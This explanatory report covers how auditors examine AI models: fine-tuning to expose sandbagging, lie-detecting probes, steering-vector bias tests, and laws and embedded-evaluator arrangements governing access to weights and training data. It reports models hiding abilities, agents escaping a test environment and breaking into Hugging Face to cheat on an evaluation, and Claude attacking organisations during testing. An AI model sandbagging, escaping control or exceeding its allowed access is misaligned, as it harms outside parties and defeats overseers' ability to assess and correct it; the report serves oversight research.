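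The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagger to full performance. One example can't teach a model a whole subject, so the ability must already have been in the weights. But some of the harmless models also improved, perhaps because the example showed them what kind of answer the test required. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than they could expect from guessing.

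This supports Casper and colleagues' premise about fine-tuning, though fine-tuning didn't reliably prove that a model had been hiding something. It was good at measuring what the model could do, which may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model is dangerous. Training on other tasks didn't work, so the example also had to come from the right test. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

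### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked in November 2026 how much an auditor could achieve with less access but more queries or more computing power. Their auditor was a probe trained on cases where the researchers knew the right answer. They varied the information it received, the number of queries and the number of weights in the probe, which was their measure of computing power. They repeated each combination 64 times on each of three tasks:

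| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Queries and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | One layer of activations |

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average decisions for two groups. If it approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to activations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is what simple statistics would suggest, because the gap depends only on outputs. With 50 people in each group, the typical sampling error in this example is

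√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.10

With 5,000 people in each group, it falls to about 0.01.

In the second task, the auditor asks how the classifier treats a certain applicant, and the developer may cheat by sending back the result for a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no decision, the probe scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. The classifier's raw score added an average of 0.08, the last layer of activations 0.06 and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it may retain details of the applicant that later layers lose.

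The developer in this experiment swapped the applicant but reported the activations truthfully. A developer who also invented the activations might be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers would be difficult. An auditor who had the weights in use could run the model on the right applicant and compare the results.

In the third task, language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights classified simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

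Because two combinations of resources can give the same score, researchers can calculate an exchange rate between them. On Gemma, a probe with token probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.932, while one with a single layer of activations and only 100 transcripts scored 0.930. One layer of activations was therefore worth about 2,900 transcripts. The rate was very different for the other models:

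| Model | Score with one layer and 100 transcripts | Transcripts needed to match it without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | About 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.936 | More than 3,000 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | More than 3,000 |

A company that wants to keep activations private could offer auditors more queries instead, but the table shows that this would not always be enough. If a regulator used Mistral to decide how many extra queries should replace access to activations, Qwen's auditors would get far too few.

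The lie detectors also worked well only on the kind of lie they had learned from. With the most transcripts and every layer, the average score was 0.99 on those lies but 0.67 on new kinds. On Llama, the score fell to 0.49 when the model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who said they wanted to cause harm. Detectors that used activations usually did worse on new kinds of lies when given more transcripts. One possible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which was missing when models lied for other reasons.

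Goyal and colleagues tested only one auditing method, so other methods might do better with the same resources. They also didn't test auditing with access to the weights or the training data.

### Looking for bias inside a model

Auditors often test a model's outputs for bias by changing a name or pronoun and checking whether the decision changes. This can miss bias because the model may infer gender from other details. If "he" usually follows "engineer" in the training data, removing the pronoun from an engineer's loan application doesn't remove the model's association between the job and men.

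Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the model's internal representation of gender instead. They recorded its activations on texts with varying associations with men and women, and used them to calculate a steering vector, v, which points from one association to the other. They then removed explicit mentions of gender from each test case and changed the activations, h, while the model made its decision. In simplified form, with v scaled to a length of 1,

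new h = h − (h · v)v + λv

The middle term removes the activations' existing gender association, and λ sets how much to add back, from −1 to 1. If v is (1, 0), an applicant's activations of (0.4, 2) become (1, 2) when λ is 1 and (−1, 2) when it is −1. If the model approves one version and rejects the other, its decision depends on gender.

Cyberey and colleagues tested this on simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The method consistently showed that decisions depended substantially on protected characteristics such as gender, even where standard output tests showed little or no bias.

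This shows that a model can use gender in a decision, but not how often it would in practice, because a real application might never produce the altered activations. Cyberey and colleagues therefore checked their results with a different kind of output test, which confirmed a risk that the standard one had missed. They also found that steering had little effect on other information relevant to the decision. The confirmation makes the internal measure more credible, but also means that a better output test could have found the bias without access to activations.

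### Checking an internal measure

Evidence from inside a model can make an audit report look well supported even if the evidence is irrelevant. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a 7-billion-weight Qwen model write reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. Yoo gave it evidence recorded inside another model as that model processed the same passage, such as which features were active. In a control condition, the evidence was recorded on a different passage.

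The reports cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence in the normal condition and 9.7 in the control. Human reviewers judged 39 of the 60 control reports largely correct about the policy but found serious faults in how they used evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The test was unusually forgiving because the writer could get the answer from the passage itself, and a stronger model might have detected the mismatch. But a reader who judged the reports only by their conclusions would have missed the problem.

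Auditors can use the same kind of control on their own tools. If a tool gives similar results when the evidence comes from the wrong case, its findings are weak evidence about the model. Tests on models with known secrets show how often the tool finds a real problem, and tests on harmless models show how often it raises a false alarm. Both kinds of test should include unfamiliar cases, since the lie detectors failed on new kinds of lies and double negatives caused errors in the sandbagging probes. A valid measure should also predict something about the outputs that the auditor can check separately, as Cyberey and colleagues did.

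### Matching access to the question

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that access should match the scope of the audit. The table applies that idea to some questions an auditor might ask:

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs, with enough queries | The difference is in the outputs |
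| Can a model recite a particular song? | Outputs, if it does | One long match is strong evidence, but a failed attempt proves little |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Activations, or preferably the weights | A false answer can look plausible |
| Is a low score on a dangerous subject genuine? | Fine-tuning | A few examples can restore a hidden ability |
| Could someone remove an open-weight model's safeguards? | Fine-tuning | The auditor has to try it |
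| Did the developer train on certain books or test questions? | Training data | A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it |
| Did the developer know about a fault before release? | Internal records | Neither the weights nor the training data record what staff knew |

For some questions, access to the weights adds nothing, as in Liu and Yang's tests on small medical networks. Answering other questions requires more than one kind of access. For example, an auditor might find a suspicious document in the training data but would have to test the model to see whether the document had any effect.

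No level of access can yet show that a model has no hidden objective or trigger. Training data would help if auditors could recognise the text that taught the behaviour, but subliminal learning shows that they may not be able to. More access gives auditors more chances to find a hidden objective or trigger, but the reliability of a clean result still depends on their methods.

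## Who is allowed to inspect weights and training data

Auditors who want to do more than ask a model questions almost always need something the developer holds, such as activations, permission to fine-tune or the training data. The Allen Institute for AI lets anyone download the weights and training data of Olmo 3. With the leading commercial models, the developer usually decides who gets access and what they may publish. Most laws on the subject require only documents, which developers write themselves. EU law goes furthest. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand a model's weights.

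### Why developers refuse

The most serious worry is theft. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the copy without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer could never get it back. Every outsider with access is another possible target. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of the most capable AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

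Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. When xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires only a summary of training data, it argued that even a summary would reveal trade secrets.

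Training data can contain users' conversations and personal details from websites, which an inspector might read. It can also contain books and songs whose owners might sue. Since the Munich rulings on song lyrics and melodies, evidence that the weights reproduce a work could also be costly for the developer.

Supervised access addresses some of these objections. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through a special interface or at the developer's offices, under confidentiality agreements, so that the weights never leave the developer's computers. This greatly reduces the risk of theft, and limits on what auditors may publish can protect trade secrets. An auditor who searches the corpus with a program also sees less personal data than one who reads it. But supervision does not reduce legal exposure, because a more effective inspection will find more evidence of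 wrongdoing. From the public's point of view, legal exposure is therefore the weakest reason to refuse access.

Lawsuits have led to supervised inspections of training data. In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors search its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. In another case, lawyers for The New York Times searched the data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper's side had requested. Whoever was right, inspectors who work on the developer's equipment depend on the developer to preserve their work.

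### What the EU's public summary leaves out

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for "general-purpose" models, which include the leading language models. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required anyone who releases such a model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Anyone whose model was already on the market by then has until August 2027. The rule applies to open-weight models too, and the summary must cover every stage of training.

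Developers fill in a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The version published in July 2025 asks for much less than an auditor would want:

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a general description of the rest | How often the model trained on each |
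| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains, by amount of content | The other 90%, and which pages came from each site |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders | Who they are and what they supplied |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The data itself |
| Synthetic data | Which publicly available models generated it | The prompts and the resulting text |
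| Total amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact amount and the mix of sources |

The size ranges are so broad that Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens fall into the same range as a corpus about 6,000 times smaller. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text. Olmo 3's mathematical web pages were 0.37% of the pool, so a developer with similar proportions would not have to name them, even if it trained its model on them four or five times. A developer that scraped 2 million websites would list 200,000 of them and would not have to describe its quality classifiers.

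A newspaper could therefore learn from the summary that its site was a major source, but a novelist could not find out whether a particular book was in the corpus. The summary would be of some help to an investigator studying subliminal learning, because it lists the publicly available models that generated synthetic data, but it doesn't show whether the new model started from the same weights as one of them.

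The AI Office also has limited scope to check the summary. Under the Act's preamble, it should monitor whether developers have met the obligation, without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. Regulators can get more detail in private, but only from documents about the data, not from the data itself. Developers must keep technical documentation that describes where the data came from and how they selected it, and the Commission can request it under Article 91.

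### When the Commission can demand the weights

Under Article 92, the European Commission can request more than documents. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can request access to a model through APIs, which programs use to send inputs and receive outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The text doesn't mention weights. The Commission would learn little about how a model behaves from source code alone.

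The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it entered into force on 10 August 2026. Article 2 of the regulation allows the Commission to request:

- access through APIs
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
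- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model

The request may cover every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. With the weights, the Commission could use gradients or fine-tune the model. Being able to change the system's state should let it alter activations, as researchers do when they steer a model. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help it check the system prompt and filters, and confirm that it was testing the model that customers use.

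The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise the developer could train its model on the test questions.

Article 92 gives source code only as an example of what the Commission can request, so a developer would probably have a weak case in objecting that the Act never mentions weights and that an implementing regulation can only fill in the Act's details. The case for demanding training data is less clear, because neither article names it. The Commission could point out that some employees have access to the corpus, or that the regulation covers "all the elements" of a model that an evaluation needs. But a developer could reply that the corpus is not an element of the model.

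The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, or if it is investigating "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of representatives from the EU's member states. Each request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline.

### A team of 36 and two possible investigations

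The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now restrict a model's availability in the EU and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 people when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

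Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of officials to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article about the letter, predicts that for now the Commission will act mainly on complaints. The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on these models, and another for whistleblowers. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of a serious incident at OpenAI from a company blog post. Benifei helped steer the Act through the European Parliament.

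In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. So it had not yet used its power to demand weights in either case.

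The regulation lets it request access before opening a formal case, and in an emergency it can keep a model off the market if there appears to be a breach of the Act. Whether the Act applies at all is a harder question. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

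An evaluation must also cover the right model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover such models even if the developer never releases them. If that is wrong, the Commission could inspect the models OpenAI sells but perhaps not this research model.

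### What American laws require

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the closest American equivalent of the EU's summary. It applies to generative AI models of any size released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, approximate number of data points and dates of collection. They must also state whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data.

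AB 2013 requires developers to disclose some things that the EU's template handles differently, such as when they collected the data and how they cleaned it. But it doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it sets no penalty of its own. A developer could comply with a fairly general description, and outsiders would gain no right to search the data.

SB 53, another California law in force since January 2026, is about safety rather than training data. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

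Developers covered by SB 53 must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

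An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement before passing the bill. The final law only requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires similar documents and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who gets access | What it reaches | When it applies |
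|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 summary | The public | A document about training data | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and information | Since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 | The Commission and its experts | Code, weights and behaviour; training data not named | Since August 2026 |
| California, AB 2013 | The public | A document about training data | Since January 2026 |
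| California, SB 53 | The public and state officials | Safety documents and incident reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Safety documents and incident reports | From January 2027 |

None of the three state laws gives an auditor access to weights or training data. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Because this is a pledge, each company can choose its evaluators and negotiate terms with them.

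### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to get much less access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and research collaborations, and says nobody should call them audits. METR had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

Until recently, developers often let outsiders test a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Staff may already have been using the model inside the company for months, and the risks depend partly on how well the company monitors it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that testing final versions could not have caught the problem behind the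 Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company gave up the right to block publication altogether. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

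OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

It is unclear how much "employee-like" access helps with weights and training data, because a company doesn't have to give every employee access to either. The EU regulation is stronger because it can cover all levels of employee access, not just a typical employee's. It also gives the Commission a legal right to insist on that access.

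### What the evaluators found

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI and published its findings in August. As Stan had reported in July, OpenAI's models broke in to cheat on an evaluation. METR looked at what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, in an investigation it calls brief.

Outsiders would struggle to study how training data and weights shape a language model by testing the finished model. Testing a model's behaviour is different from tracing that behaviour to the training that produced it, and a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acted.

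METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of how the terms of access affect what the public learns:

| Work published in 2026 | What METR saw | The companies' control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March | Internal models, their written reasoning and other private evidence at four companies | Could withhold private evidence, but had no editorial control |
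| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic, 5 November | The private report and extensive other data | Could redact any private information; redacted most of the strongest evidence |

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods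 would detect a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered employee-like access, so it provides little evidence about how well embedding works. But the private version of the report included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

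METR had much deeper access for the November assessment. It studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, because a large enough speed-up could make dangerous abilities arrive sooner. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the report's central estimate as just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above 2 was also plausible according to the report. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

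The public statement accurately described Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. The same access affected METR's view of the risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

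Readers can't fully check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list what was missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

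### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

An evaluator inside a company depends on that company for access and may hesitate to publish harsh findings for fear of losing it. Staff who share an office with the people they assess may also come to agree with them. A company under pressure could choose a more lenient evaluator next time, since no American law described here requires it to keep the current one.

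METR has some protection against financial dependence on AI companies. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money. Anthropic's announcement also says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate.

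METR's published criticism is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. The October and November reviews also disagreed with Anthropic on important points, although Anthropic could have vetoed the October one. METR was clearly willing to criticise a company that controlled its access. But readers can't tell from the published reports whether any evaluator chose milder words or avoided a line of inquiry, and METR's staff had been embedded for only about three weeks when the November assessment came out.

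For now, redaction seems a more serious limit than evaluators' loss of independence. Even when an evaluator is honest, redaction can leave the public with no way to test its conclusion. Letting a second evaluator see the same evidence would be a partial remedy. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in comments quoted by EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

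The Commission could provide such a check, because a company cannot choose which regulator inspects it. But the Commission may have trouble finding qualified people. Before appointing an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance, but its work inside Anthropic and OpenAI would probably count against it if the Commission needed someone to evaluate those companies' models.
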